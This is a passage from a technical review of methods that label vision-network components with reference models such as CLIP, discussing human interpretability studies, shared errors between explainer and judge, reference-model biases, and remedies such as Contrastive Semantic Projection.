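Their own study replaces the choice between two images with other tasks. They trained SAEs on the final representations of six vision transformers. Two had learned from ImageNet's class labels, and the other four were foundation models. For each of 559 ImageNet images, they selected the three latents that contributed most to the model's prediction. Participants saw an artificial image made to activate the latent, nine of its top images, and heatmaps of where it was active. They then either clicked where they thought the latent would be active in a new image, or described the latent in their own words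 and rated their confidence.

The clicks give a *localizability* score, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. *Plausibility* is the average CLIP similarity between a description and crops from the top images, with chance at 0.19. *Agreement* is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same latent, measured with mpnet. The analysis used about 13,400 responses from 377 participants:

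| Model | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, supervised | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B, supervised | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

All four foundation models scored below ViT-B, the supervised model of the same size, on localizability, plausibility and agreement. DINOv2 had the lowest localizability and agreement but the highest confidence. People can evidently feel sure they understand a component when they don't, so their confidence is weak evidence that a description is correct.

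Colin and colleagues found no significant correlation between interpretability and performance at classification, segmentation or grouping image regions into objects. They conclude that capability and interpretability are largely independent. Better performance didn't bring clearer components in the six models they tested, but six models are too few to establish independence. With a sample that small, a correlation needs to be above about 0.81 in size to be significant, and the one between plausibility and segmentation was −0.77. The results are therefore also consistent with a fairly strong tendency for more capable models to be harder to interpret.

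Models scored higher when their latents responded to smaller regions of an image. This concentration was the best predictor of the scores, with correlations of 0.91 for localizability and 0.99 for plausibility. DINOv3, whose training encourages local features, did much better than DINOv2 on localizability. These results suggest that some poor automatic labels come from components that people can't describe well either.

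### When the explainer and the judge share an error

Many of these tests use one model to judge another model's labels. If both models make the same mistake, a wrong label can pass.

Testing a label with generated images can give a wrong label a high score. For example, if a researcher tests the label "spider" for Bouanani and colleagues' spiderweb neuron, the image generator may well draw spiders in their webs, and the webs will activate the neuron. Photographs of spiders on bare walls would reveal the mistake, but the test doesn't include any.

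In the SemanticLens benchmark, the explainer and the judge also both use CLIP models. SemanticLens chooses its labels with Mobile-CLIP, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 encodes its prompts with a CLIP text encoder. The two CLIP models are different, but both learned to match images with captions and may have picked up similar associations. Switching to a generator without a CLIP encoder would remove only part of the problem, because the new generator's training data might also contain many pictures of spiders in webs.

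INVERT provides a partial control because it gets its labels from human annotations. If shared errors dominated the benchmark, the two methods that use CLIP should beat INVERT in every test. INVERT still came first on four of the five networks with ImageNet's class names, but it came last on all five with Paco's labels. Shared errors among the other methods could explain that last result, but so could INVERT's preference for narrow concepts.

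*CoSy* has a similar problem in one of its checks, which uses CLIP's embedding space to test whether generated images resemble real photographs of the same class. A second check avoids CLIP by comparing how the output neurons of four classifiers respond to generated and real images of their class. The responses largely overlapped, with slightly higher activations for the generated images. This is good evidence that generated images resemble real ones for ImageNet classes such as "coffee mug", but the check doesn't cover the textures and object parts that hidden neurons often respond to.

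Tests that use human labels or a different type of model are more independent. The 95.0 per cent accuracy on output neurons depends only on ImageNet's class names. The similarity scores for longer word lists depend on the text model used to compare the words. MILAN's labels were slightly closer to the class names than Network Dissection's when compared using CLIP's own text encoder (0.71 against 0.69), but further away when compared using mpnet. CLIP-Dissect's labels were the closest with both models.

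Colin and colleagues' plausibility score has the same weakness, since it uses CLIP to judge descriptions of components from several models, including the same version of CLIP. They repeated the scoring with six other vision-language encoders, and the new scores correlated with the originals at 0.74 to 0.94, but these encoders may share errors with CLIP. The localizability score is more independent because it compares people's clicks with heatmaps from the studied network. CLIP also ranks first on this score among the four foundation models, though only by 0.1 points over DINOv3.

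## How do the reference model's biases enter the explanations?

SemanticLens and CLIP-Dissect both depend on the reference model's image and text encoders. An error in either can lead to a wrong statement about the studied network, even though the reference model had no part in that network's training or decisions.

An error in the reference model can also appear in many of the audits that use it. *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, an article from the Berlin research institute BIFOLD, describes models like CLIP as a "single point of failure" because systems built on them can inherit their flaws. An auditor who labelled ten networks with one reference model might find the same false association in all ten, and the repeated result would seem to confirm the finding.

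### Two components with the same label

The simplest flaw occurs when the reference model barely distinguishes between two concepts. Suppose a classifier sorts snail shells by the direction in which they coil. Component L responds to left-coiling shells and component R to right-coiling ones. The reference space has three dimensions. The first is high for shells, the second is high for beaches, and the third is negative for left-coiling shells and positive for right-coiling ones.

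The image encoder hardly registers the direction, so the crops average (8, 4, −1) for L and (8, 4, 1) for R. Both vectors have length 9. The text encoder separates the phrases better. It puts "left-coiling shell" at (2, 1, −2) and "right-coiling shell" at (2, 2, 1), both of length 3. These are the cosine similarities:

| | "left-coiling shell" | "right-coiling shell" |
|---|---|---|
| Component L | 22/27 ≈ 0.81 | 23/27 ≈ 0.85 |
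| Component R | 18/27 ≈ 0.67 | 25/27 ≈ 0.93 |

SemanticLens would label both components "right-coiling shell". Their embeddings have a similarity of 79/81, or 0.98, so they would score as redundant, as if the network stored one concept twice. An auditor might wrongly conclude that the network has no component for left-coiling shells and could do without one of these two. Deleting L would remove the evidence for one of the classes.

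If we replace only the image encoder with one that registers direction eight times as strongly, the averages become (8, 4, −8) and (8, 4, 8). L then scores 1 for "left-coiling shell" and 0.44 for "right-coiling shell", while R scores 0.11 and 0.89. The crops and phrases have not changed, so the reference model alone caused the error.

CLIP-Dissect would get the labels right even with the weaker encoder. With the constant a at 10 and only these two phrases, "left-coiling shell" has a probability of 0.41 on L's images and 0.07 on R's. With λ at 0.6, the penalty for phrases that also match other components gives L a higher score for "left" (−0.04) than for "right" (−0.36). But if the image encoder did not distinguish direction at all, the phrase scores would be the same for both kinds of shell, and CLIP-Dissect would fail too. The activations, which come from the studied network, would still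 show that L and R never respond to the same shell.

### Words with more than one meaning

Errors can also start with the phrase. *From What to How* provides the best evidence. CLIP is the studied network there, but it scores images against phrases by cosine similarity, as it does when it serves as a reference model. Its failures therefore indicate what can go wrong with labels.

Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues found the more than 220 failures mentioned earlier in one encoder, ViT-B/16. They looked at images from other classes that scored nearly as high for a class name as the class's own images did. The flagged latents were far more relevant to the score there than on about 200 images of the class itself. The failures were of four kinds:

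| Kind of failure | Cases |
|---|---|
| Compound nouns, such as "Egyptian cat" | 78 |
| Words with several meanings, such as "crane" | 76 |
| Spurious correlations | 57 |
| Text in the image | 21 |

Two thirds of the cases come from the wording of the class name. The proportions would differ for another list of names, but many concept sets contain ambiguous words. Suppose an auditor lists "crane" as a valid concept for a class of wading birds. A component that responds to building-site cranes could get a high valid score, and the auditor would miss a spurious feature. An image that matches only one word of a compound noun may also score too high.

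To find out which latents produced a high score, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues multiplied each latent's activation by its gradient, as described earlier. An older technique, the *Logit Lens*, only compares the latent's direction v with the phrase's embedding t. For CLIP's last layer, they showed that activation times gradient is approximately a positive factor times

a [cos(v, t) − cos(x, t) · cos(v, x)]

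where a is the latent's activation and x is the image's embedding. Suppose v has a similarity of 0.2 with the phrase and 0.8 with the image, and the image has a similarity of 0.25 with the phrase. The bracket is then 0.2 − 0.25 · 0.8 = 0. The latent resembles the phrase, but making it slightly stronger wouldn't change the image's score.

The deletion tests suggested that, in the two largest encoders, some very active latents contribute nothing to the score or even lower it. So anyone who finds a latent for skin colour in a reference model, even a very active one, still has to test whether it affects any labels.

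Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues also measured how much the wording of the phrase matters. Their measure was the AUC for telling real images of a class from the misleading ones. They compared the short class name with ImageNet's full name, which often adds synonyms, and with templates such as "an image of a crane". The table gives the change in AUC, with its standard error:

| | Templates | Full name | Both |
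|---|---|---|---|
| Several meanings | 0.020 ± 0.032 | 0.135 ± 0.028 | 0.151 ± 0.028 |
| Compound nouns | −0.001 ± 0.022 | 0.060 ± 0.020 | 0.055 ± 0.021 |
| Text in the image | 0.063 ± 0.033 | 0.068 ± 0.038 | 0.117 ± 0.033 |
| Spurious correlations | −0.002 ± 0.011 | −0.001 ± 0.011 | −0.005 ± 0.012 |

Using the full name helps most with ambiguous words. Templates alone, which SemanticLens uses by default, do little for them and leave "crane" as ambiguous as before. No change of wording helped with spurious correlations. In those cases, the error comes from what CLIP associates with the phrase, even though the phrase itself may be clear.

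### Text that the reference model reads

CLIP learned from captions, which often repeat the words visible in a picture, so it can respond to the text in a picture instead of the objects. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a photograph of a cat with the word "Goose" written across it, which CLIP classifies as a goose.

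Text in images also affects the similarity between them, which SemanticLens uses to compare components. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) studied this with BiLRP, a method that divides the similarity of two images among pairs of image regions. The paper found that the similarity CLIP computed between two photographs of garbage trucks relied on a text logo in the lower left corner of both. Two models trained on images without captions, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, relied on the truck.

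They then trained a linear classifier on CLIP's embeddings to distinguish eight kinds of truck. It classified 85.0 per cent of the original test images correctly, but only 80.5 per cent when every image had a logo added. The classifier kept most of its accuracy, so CLIP evidently represents more than the text, but the loss is large enough to matter when the top phrases for a component are close together.

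Average accuracy can hide these biases. Kauffmann and colleagues built a COVID-19 classifier on PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP adapted to medical images. Its accuracy averaged 88.6 per cent over the two classes. The X-rays came from two collections. The classifier made no mistakes on the larger one, but in the smaller, more varied one it classified 40 per cent of the negative cases as COVID-19. Using BiLRP, they found that PubMedCLIP represented X-rays of COVID-19 patients as similar partly because the images carried similar written annotations.

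Suppose an ImageNet classifier has a component that responds to pale lettering over a photograph. Its crops show cats, streets and cups, all with the watermark "Alpine Pictures". A reference model that can read the watermark could label the component "mountain". In an audit of the class "alp", the component would then count as valid, even though it responds to the lettering and the classifier may not be able to read.

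Watermark components can also be hard to spot from their clarity scores. Liu and colleagues found that latents which respond to text tend to have low clarity in CLIP's space, because their images have little in common apart from the text. The garbage truck result is consistent with this, since the trucks look alike as well as sharing a logo. An auditor who inspected only high-clarity components could therefore miss the kind of artefact the audit is meant to find.

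Even the colour of text can affect its embedding. In *Seeing Red, Thinking Bad*, Ide, Yamada and colleagues (2026) rendered single words in different colours and compared CLIP's image embeddings with pairs of opposite concepts. On the axis from negative to positive, the same word was closer to the positive end in green and closer to the negative end in blue.

### Traces of the camera and the image file

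Some image properties that affect the embeddings are almost invisible to people. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić et al., ICCV 2025) tested 47 image encoders by training linear classifiers to predict from an embedding how the image had been processed. With embeddings from the best models trained on image–caption pairs, the group that includes CLIP, the classifiers were over 80 per cent accurate at predicting the level of JPEG compression (out of six) and the amount of sharpening or resizing.

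To test for traces of the camera, researchers covered the central 90 per cent of each photograph, which left almost nothing recognisable. With most of the caption-trained encoders, a classifier could still tell smartphones from other cameras more than 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

These traces influence which images count as similar. Ramos and colleagues took uncovered photographs, found each one's ten nearest neighbours, and measured how many came from the same type of camera:

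| Encoder | Neighbours from the same type of camera |
|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 70.1% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | 58.6% |
| DINO ResNet-50 | 58.0% |
| ConvNeXt-L, supervised | 56.8% |
| DINOv2 ViT-L/14 | 54.0% |
| ViT-H/14, supervised | 52.8% |

People may photograph different things with phones than with other cameras, which could explain part of these figures. Ramos and colleagues therefore photographed 730 objects and scenes twice from the same angle, once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera. Given one photograph as a query, each encoder had to find its partner. Some encoders did this almost perfectly when the other candidates came from the same type of camera as the partner, but accuracy could drop below 85 per cent when they came from the same type as the query. The difference was largest for caption-trained encoders.

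A semantic embedding averages 30 crops, so these traces should largely cancel when the crops come from many different cameras and files, but they remain when the crops share a source. For example, one scanner might have produced most of a hospital's images of a certain disease. Two components that respond to different signs of the disease could then look more alike than they are. Cropping might also add a trace, because a crop of an eye must be enlarged more than a crop of a whole dog. None of these studies measured how much either effect changes a component's label.

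The problem is more serious for an audit when the studied network itself uses the scanner's trace to make its diagnosis. The reference model may detect the trace too, and group the affected components together. But the group will still get whichever phrase on the list fits best, probably the name of something visible in the images. A reader would then see a medical label on components that had learned to recognise a scanner.

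### Fixed phrases and trained classifiers

Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues used images with misleading features to test two methods, comparing images with phrases and training a linear classifier on the embeddings. Comparing images with phrases was more robust to spurious correlations, but linear classifiers coped better with ambiguous names and with text in the image.

A likely reason is that a linear classifier learns from the dataset's own labels. If most photographs of a class share a background, the classifier can give weight to that background. The embedding of a phrase can't adapt to the dataset, although it can contain associations from the captions CLIP was trained on.

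The comparison somewhat favours phrases because the test included 50 spurious features that Neuhaus and colleagues had found in ImageNet classifiers. Those features are likely to mislead another classifier trained on ImageNet. The result supports using phrases when the worry is an artefact of one dataset, but it is less reassuring about associations that are common across the web.

In Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues' skin lesion case, the linear classifier, not the encoder (WhyLesionCLIP), turned a feature into a shortcut. The classifier learned from 3,629 melanomas and 4,000 other lesions. Two latents for red or pink skin had 4.9 and 2.8 per cent of the total relevance to "not melanoma". A red tint made the classifier miss more melanomas but raised its accuracy on other lesions from 68.1 to 82.8 per cent. Both changes would be expected if the classifier treated redness as a sign that a lesion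 was harmless.

In the second classifier, which was trained on embeddings with random shifts in redness, one of the latents became evidence for melanoma instead of against it. That can be medically valid if the redness is in the lesion itself. So the same encoder feature supported opposite diagnoses in two classifiers, only one of which relied heavily on the shortcut.

WhyLesionCLIP was also the reference model in the SemanticLens melanoma audit. Its strong response to redness probably helped the auditors find the red-skin neurons, but it did not show which diagnosis those neurons supported.

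A reference model that responds strongly to redness can also cause false alarms. Suppose a neuron responds to the sharp edge of a lesion, but most of its crops happen to show reddish skin. If the reference model responds more strongly to redness than to edges, it may label the neuron "red skin". The auditor would then prune a neuron that carries legitimate information.

### Social bias in the reference model

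An audit for discrimination can go wrong if the reference model has its own social biases. *Strengths and Limitations of Word-Based Task Explainability in Vision Language Models*, by Bertolini, Comte and colleagues (2025), cites a study by Mandal, Little and Leavy which found that CLIP associates "programmer" with men and "homemaker" with women. With such a reference model, a component that responds to men at desks might get the label "programmer" while one that responds to women at desks gets a different label, even if the studied network treats the two groups the same way.

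Bertolini and colleagues also tested whether an explanation in words can reveal a bias that they had deliberately introduced. They embedded chest X-rays, some showing an enlarged heart, with CLIP and with UniMedCLIP, a medical variant. They trained a linear classifier to detect the condition, then approximated its weights with a weighted sum of word embeddings. A positive weight for a word means that the classifier associates the word with the condition.

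In one experiment, they blurred or brightened the images of one class. The weights of words such as "blurred", "dark" and "bright" mostly changed as expected, although UniMedCLIP hardly responded to the blur. In the other, they increased the share of men among patients with the disease from one dataset to the next. The weight of "male" should have risen, but the weights of both sex words barely changed, and both models gave "female" a higher weight than "male".

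Bertolini and colleagues think the words "male" and "female" probably failed to capture how the image embeddings represent sex, though the classifier may also never have used the patient's sex. When they used the method to pick out the X-rays most typical of each word, its picks matched the patients' sex little more often than chance. They also cite Yang and colleagues, who found that another chest X-ray model's embeddings predicted patients' demographic groups more accurately than radiologists could. An image encoder can therefore contain information about sex that the words "male" and "female" don't capture. Comparing the heart classifier's error rates for men and women would have tested more directly whether it used sex.

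An auditor who searches for "female" and finds nothing therefore has only weak evidence that the network ignores sex. A search can miss a concept even when it has an everyday name and the reference model's image encoder represents it.

Bertolini and colleagues also found that both models' similarity scores favoured the word "male" across the X-rays, whatever the patient's sex. This resembles the bonus described earlier, which can raise a phrase's similarity to every image and which the null embedding doesn't remove. An auditor who counted labels could therefore find too many "male" components in every network. A search for one phrase is less vulnerable, because the phrase's bonus is the same for all components and doesn't change their ranking.

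The SemanticLens search for "person" is harder to interpret because Mobile-CLIP ranked the matches. The top matches in the ResNet50v2 were neurons for hijabs and dark skin, but the network may also have had neurons for other groups that Mobile-CLIP placed further from the word "person". The finding that the dark-skin neuron contributed to "steel drum" is stronger, because the relevance was computed from the ResNet50v2 itself and people could check the neuron's top images.

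### Separating the reference model from other causes

A wrong label doesn't always come from the reference model. Bouanani and colleagues describe the carton neuron's crops with a simple model in which each embedding is a mixture of the neuron's concept c and a co-occurring feature f, here the cat. If the crops contain the cat with an average strength β, their average is proportional to

c + βf

The cat remains in the average whenever β isn't zero, even if the reference model represents both things perfectly. The error then comes from the examples. A concept set can cause a similar error. If a neuron's crops show empty webs and the set contains "spider" but not "spiderweb", even a good reference model may match the crops to "spider".

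One way to identify the cause is to change one ingredient at a time:

| If the label becomes correct after | the main cause was probably |
|---|---|
| using crops without the co-occurring object | confounded examples |
| adding a more suitable phrase | the concept set |
| changing only the reference model | the reference model |

The causes can also combine. Kauffmann and colleagues found that in photographs of fish, CLIP's similarities relied on human faces and hardly on the fish. Suppose a neuron responds to fish, and an angler's face appears in half of its crops. If the reference model represents "fish" and "face" by perpendicular vectors of length 1, the average over the crops is one part fish to half a part face. Its similarity is 0.89 with "fish" and 0.45 with "face", so the label is right. If the face vector instead has length 3, the average is one part fish to one and a half parts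 face. The similarities become 0.55 and 0.83, and the neuron gets the label "face".

Better examples or a different reference model would correct this label. Without either, the audit would report that the network recognises fish by the people holding them. Some networks may do this, but here the only evidence for it would be the reference model's emphasis on faces.

### Swapping the reference model

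Dreyer and colleagues tested the influence of the reference model directly. They labelled the neurons from their benchmark with three CLIP models and scored the labels with generated images as before. These are the averages over five classifiers and three concept sets, with standard errors:

| | Mobile-CLIP | OpenAI's CLIP | CLIP trained on LAION |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticLens | 0.542 ± 0.029 | 0.518 ± 0.031 | 0.491 ± 0.024 |
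| CLIP-Dissect | 0.576 ± 0.027 | 0.586 ± 0.029 | 0.580 ± 0.029 |

SemanticLens's scores differ by up to 0.051 and CLIP-Dissect's by up to 0.010. If the averages were independent, the 0.051 difference would have a standard error of about 0.038, so chance could easily explain it.

But the averages are not independent, because all three models labelled the same neurons. The standard errors mainly reflect how much scores differ between the 15 combinations of classifier and concept set. With Mobile-CLIP, SemanticLens's scores range from 0.393 to 0.774, and this spread alone gives the standard error of 0.029. A better test would check whether the difference between two reference models is consistent across combinations. It could be consistent even though the scores vary a lot from one combination to another.

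There is some sign of this. Dreyer and colleagues repeated the swap with and without a prompt template, and with two ways of ranking the top images. Mobile-CLIP came first and the LAION model last for SemanticLens in all four versions. But the versions used the same classifiers and concept sets, so they aren't four independent confirmations.

Changing the wording of the prompt affected the scores about as much as changing the reference model. Adding a template raised SemanticLens's scores by 0.045 to 0.064 in the version shown in the table, and CLIP-Dissect's by at most 0.011. CLIP-Dissect may be less sensitive to both changes because its penalty can correct for a phrase that scores too high everywhere, as in the shell example.

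The three models can have similar average scores and still label individual neurons differently. For example, two models could score equally if each correctly labelled a different half of the neurons. The scores also can't reveal an error common to all three models. All three are CLIP models trained to match images with captions, and Kauffmann and colleagues attribute CLIP's emphasis on text and faces to this kind of training. The generated images used to judge the labels may reflect some of the same biases.

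The discussion in the SemanticLens preprint of January 2025 presents foundation models as "domain experts" and doesn't mention their biases as a limitation. Four months later, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues, several of whom also worked on SemanticLens, acknowledged in *From What to How* that their labels depend on Mobile-CLIP, which "may itself be affected by spurious correlations or ambiguous language". This problem is less likely to affect their list of CLIP's failures than the labels, because they flagged the latents using relevance scores from the studied encoder and people then looked at the images.

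## How can errors from the reference model be detected and reduced?

A researcher who distrusts a label can use the same reference model differently, switch to another one, or test the studied network without any reference model. The first option usually takes the least work.

### Contrastive Semantic Projection

To keep SemanticLens from labelling the carton neuron "cat", Bouanani and colleagues extended it with *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (CSP). Like FALCON, CSP uses similar images that barely activate the neuron, but it subtracts their content from the embeddings instead of deleting words from a list.

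Let a(x) be the neuron's activation for image x, μ its average activation over the probing dataset, and F(x) the image's embedding, scaled to length 1. For each strongly activating image x_k⁺, CSP finds the most similar image among those that activate the neuron less than average:

x_k⁻ = argmax F(x_k⁺) · F(x), over all x with a(x) < μ

It then removes what the two images share:

v_k(γ) = F(x_k⁺) − γ [F(x_k⁺) · F(x_k⁻)] F(x_k⁻)

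The part after γ is the component of the first vector that points in the direction of the second. The setting γ controls how much of it CSP subtracts, from nothing at 0 to all of it at 1. Finally, CSP adds up the results, weighted by activation:

ϑ(γ) = Σ_k a(x_k⁺) v_k(γ)

An image with an activation of 9 therefore counts three times as much as one with an activation of 3. The label is the phrase whose embedding has the highest dot product with ϑ(γ).

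Suppose the space has three dimensions, for cardboard, containers and cats. A photograph of a cat in a carton has the vector (4, 4, 7)/9. The most similar photograph that barely activates the neuron shows a cat in a basket, at (0, 5, 12)/13. Their dot product is 8/9. A carton is a cardboard container, so the phrase "carton" is at (1, 1, 0)/√2, while "cardboard" is at (1, 0, 0) and "cat" at (0, 0, 1). These are the scores for this one pair:

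| γ | Remaining vector | "cat" | "carton" | "cardboard" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.44, 0.44, 0.78) | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | (0.44, 0.27, 0.37) | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| 1 | (0.44, 0.10, −0.04) | −0.04 | 0.39 | 0.44 |

Without the subtraction, the label is "cat". Subtracting half of the shared part gives the correct label, "carton". Subtracting all of it gives "cardboard", because a basket is also a container, so the projection removes most of what distinguishes a carton from cardboard. If the contrasting photograph had shown a cat on a lawn, at (0, 0, 1), full projection would have given "carton".

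Bouanani and colleagues call this *over-projection* and found real cases of it. For example, one SAE latent responds to elephants, and its contrasting images showed other animals in the same habitat. CSP labelled this latent "elephant tree", a plant, when γ was 1, and "African elephant" when γ was 0.5.

### How much CSP improves labels

The main experiment covered 200 units in each of two ResNets and two SAEs trained on a CLIP model, with 30 image pairs per unit and the class names of ImageNet-21k as the concept set. An image generator drew pictures of each label. The score is the unit's average activation on these pictures, as a percentage of its highest activation on the probing images:

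| | SemanticLens | CLIP-Dissect | Linear Explanations | CSP, γ = 0.5 | CSP, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 28.2 | 31.1 | 31.0 | 31.2 | 34.4 |
| ResNet-101 | 35.3 | 36.2 | 34.6 | 37.4 | 37.1 |
| SAE that keeps the top 64 latents | 50.4 | 53.2 | 53.7 | 57.3 | 57.2 |
| SAE with a sparsity penalty | 29.0 | 33.4 | 29.2 | 32.3 | 34.7 |

With γ set to 1, CSP scores on average about 5 points higher than SemanticLens and 2.4 points higher than CLIP-Dissect. The standard errors are around 2 points, but all the methods labelled the same units, and the gains were statistically significant in paired tests.

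Some of the gain may come from the weighting, but the experiment didn't measure weighting alone, because the reported scores with γ at 0 are identical to those of SemanticLens, which doesn't weight its images. The projection clearly helps, since the score on the first SAE rose from 52.6 to 58.4 as γ went from 0.1 to 0.9. Weighting probably explains why CSP's score fell less than SemanticLens's on the ResNet-50 when Bouanani and colleagues used 100 images per unit instead of 30. CSP's score fell by 4 per cent and SemanticLens's by 14 per cent.

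On real photographs, CSP has only a small advantage over SemanticLens. The correlation between a unit's activations and SigLIP's scores for its label averaged 0.242 for CSP and 0.233 for SemanticLens. Linear Explanations, which fits its labels to the whole range of activations, averaged 0.276. CSP seems better at naming what activates a unit most than at describing everything the unit responds to.

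Contrasting images also help a vision-language model propose candidate labels. Bouanani and colleagues showed InternVL models nine top images for each of 200 SAE latents and asked for three labels per latent. On average, 390 of the 600 labels were distinct, compared with 529 when the models also saw nine contrasting images. One latent's top images showed women in various settings, and its contrasting images showed mostly men. The labels mentioned women consistently only when the models saw both sets.

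### The melanoma study

Bouanani and colleagues also labelled 64 SAE latents from WhyLesionCLIP, the skin lesion model, using 16 image pairs for each. They had no image generator for skin lesions, so they measured how well activations correlated with scores from DermLIP, another dermatology model. The concept set started with eight diagnoses, and GPT-5.2 proposed further labels, either from the top images alone or from both kinds of image:

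| | Diagnoses only | With labels from top images | With labels from both kinds of image |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticLens | 0.183 | 0.160 | 0.200 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.215 | 0.228 | 0.229 |
| CSP, γ = 1 | 0.122 | 0.181 | 0.216 |
| CSP, γ = 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.216 | 0.253 |

Full projection did badly because skin photographs look so alike. The top images and their contrasting images had an average similarity of 0.96, so full projection leaves a vector only √(1 − 0.96²) = 0.28 times as long as the original, and much of what remains may be noise. With γ at 0.5, CSP had the highest score in the last column, but its lead over CLIP-Dissect is only about one standard error.

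When the eight diagnoses were the only choices, both versions of CSP did worse than SemanticLens, probably because the subtraction leaves a specific detail that no diagnosis describes. For one latent, several methods chose "trichoscopic close-up", which describes how the photographs were taken. The contrasting images were the same kind of close-up, and only CSP chose "longitudinal nail streaks".

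### What contrast cannot recover

CSP can strengthen a distinction that is weak in the reference model's embeddings. In the snail shell example, SemanticLens labelled both components "right-coiling shell" because the two kinds of shell had nearly identical embeddings, (8, 4, −1) and (8, 4, 1). If each kind is the contrast for the other, full projection leaves the direction (2, 1, −20) for component L and (2, 1, 20) for component R. L then has a similarity of 0.75 with "left-coiling shell" and −0.23 with "right-coiling shell". R has similarities of −0.58 and 0.43 respectively, so both components get the correct label.

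However, if the encoder gave both kinds of shell exactly the same vector, the projection would leave nothing. CSP also relies on the reference model to choose the contrasting images, and Bouanani and colleagues acknowledge that both steps inherit its blind spots. The pairs can still help a person notice the difference, because the studied network's activations determine which images are eligible as contrasts, so a left-coiling shell might well be paired with a right-coiling one.

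### Specialist reference models

General reference models can be almost useless for naming what is in a specialist image. *A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts* (Yang, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) tested several CLIP models on five sets of skin lesion images, where the models chose diagnoses by comparing images with phrases. OpenAI's CLIP averaged 35.9 per cent and the open version, OpenCLIP, averaged 36.1, while random guessing would average 37.9. Yet linear classifiers trained on the same two models' image embeddings averaged 76.8 and 81.2 per cent. The image encoders evidently captured much of what distinguishes the lesions, but the phrases didn't match it, and labelling depends on that match.

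To improve the reference model, Yang and colleagues trained WhyLesionCLIP, starting from OpenCLIP. GPT-4V wrote clinical reports for 56,590 images from the ISIC archive, and a language model broke the reports into short findings, which gave 438,000 image–text pairs. WhyLesionCLIP did better than all six other CLIP models in the comparison, both with phrases and with linear classifiers. A similar model for chest X-rays averaged 56.5 per cent with phrases, while OpenAI's CLIP averaged 28.4. The X-ray model averaged only 45.7 when the reports were not broken into findings, so the quality of the text matters a lot.

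A specialist model has its own risks. WhyLesionCLIP learned from descriptions by GPT-4V, so it may repeat that model's mistakes. It also learned from the same archive as the melanoma classifier that Dreyer and colleagues used it to audit, so both may have learned the same quirks of that data. Yang and colleagues suspect that its training partly rewarded telling patients apart instead of recognising diseases. Hugging Face's *Model Card for WhyLesionCLIP* repeats this warning and rules out clinical use.

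Some fields have no such model. Researchers can try to train one on machine-written captions, but this requires a captioning model that works well in that field. In the melanoma study, the InternVL models tended to produce generic, non-medical labels, so Bouanani and colleagues switched to GPT-5.2. *LINE* notes that medical and satellite imaging may also lack good image generators, which are needed to test labels on generated images. Researchers can still use example images and an encoder trained without captions to search for components, then ask experts to name the ones they find.

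### Agreement between reference models

Another check is to label the components with several reference models and compare the labels, or compare how each model ranks the components for a phrase. Disagreement is easier to interpret than agreement because at least one model must be missing something, and a person can look at those components first.

Suppose three reference models each mislabel 20 per cent of components. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong about only 0.8 per cent of components and all three are right about 51.2 per cent, so when they agree, the label is wrong at most 1.5 per cent of the time. But if 15 of each model's 20 percentage points of error come from an association that all three learned from the web, the label is wrong about 17 per cent of the time when they agree, which is only slightly better than the 20 per cent error rate of one model.

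*Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) found evidence of shared errors by looking for pairs of images that CLIP can hardly tell apart. Each pair had a similarity above 0.95 in CLIP's space but below 0.6 in the space of DINOv2, which learned without captions. The paper sorted the differences within pairs into nine kinds, including orientation (such as which way a dog is facing) and the number of objects. It then tested ten CLIP-type models from five projects on matching images with descriptions, using 15 pairs for each kind. The best model on orientation got four of the 15 pairs right. Larger models and more training data helped with only two of the nine kinds, one of which was colour and appearance.

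The search for pairs used one of OpenAI's models, so that model was bound to do badly on them. The other projects' models weren't used in the search, so their low scores suggest a common weakness. Further training can reduce this weakness. *un²CLIP* (2025) describes a method that raised the average scores of several CLIP models on these pairs, though scores for several kinds of difference stayed low.

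Shared failures also occur with unusual photographs. *Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users* (2023) reports that every CLIP variant tested was less accurate on photographs taken by blind and low-vision people than on images from the web.

Comparing reference models is more informative when they were trained on different data. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) found that models trained on different subsets of LAION had the same pattern of strengths and weaknesses. LAION models were more robust to changes in shape, while models trained on OpenAI's data were more robust to changes in background and pose. Agreement between a LAION model and an OpenAI model is therefore stronger evidence than agreement between two LAION models, although the two could still share errors because both learned from web captions.

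DINOv2 is more independent because its training used no captions, and it can show that two components with the same CLIP label have visibly different crops.

### Tests without a reference model

Looking at the concept examples is the simplest way to catch a label that doesn't fit. In Bouanani and colleagues' study, several methods labeled one SAE latent "spider". Nearly all its top images showed a spider in a web, but the fifth showed a web without a spider, which suggests that the latent responds to webs. If every image had shown both, a reader couldn't have told which one the latent responded to. People also can't see most traces of a camera or image file, and the top images may leave out much of what a component responds to. Rating more images addresses the last problem. *Beyond Top Activations* uses Bayes' rule to combine raters' answers, which reduces the number of ratings needed for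 the same accuracy to about a fifth.

Editing one feature of an input can separate it from others that always occur with it. If a researcher adds a spider to a photograph of a bare wall and the component stays inactive, the label "spider" is wrong. The same edit can also show whether the network's decision depends on the feature, even without any component labels.

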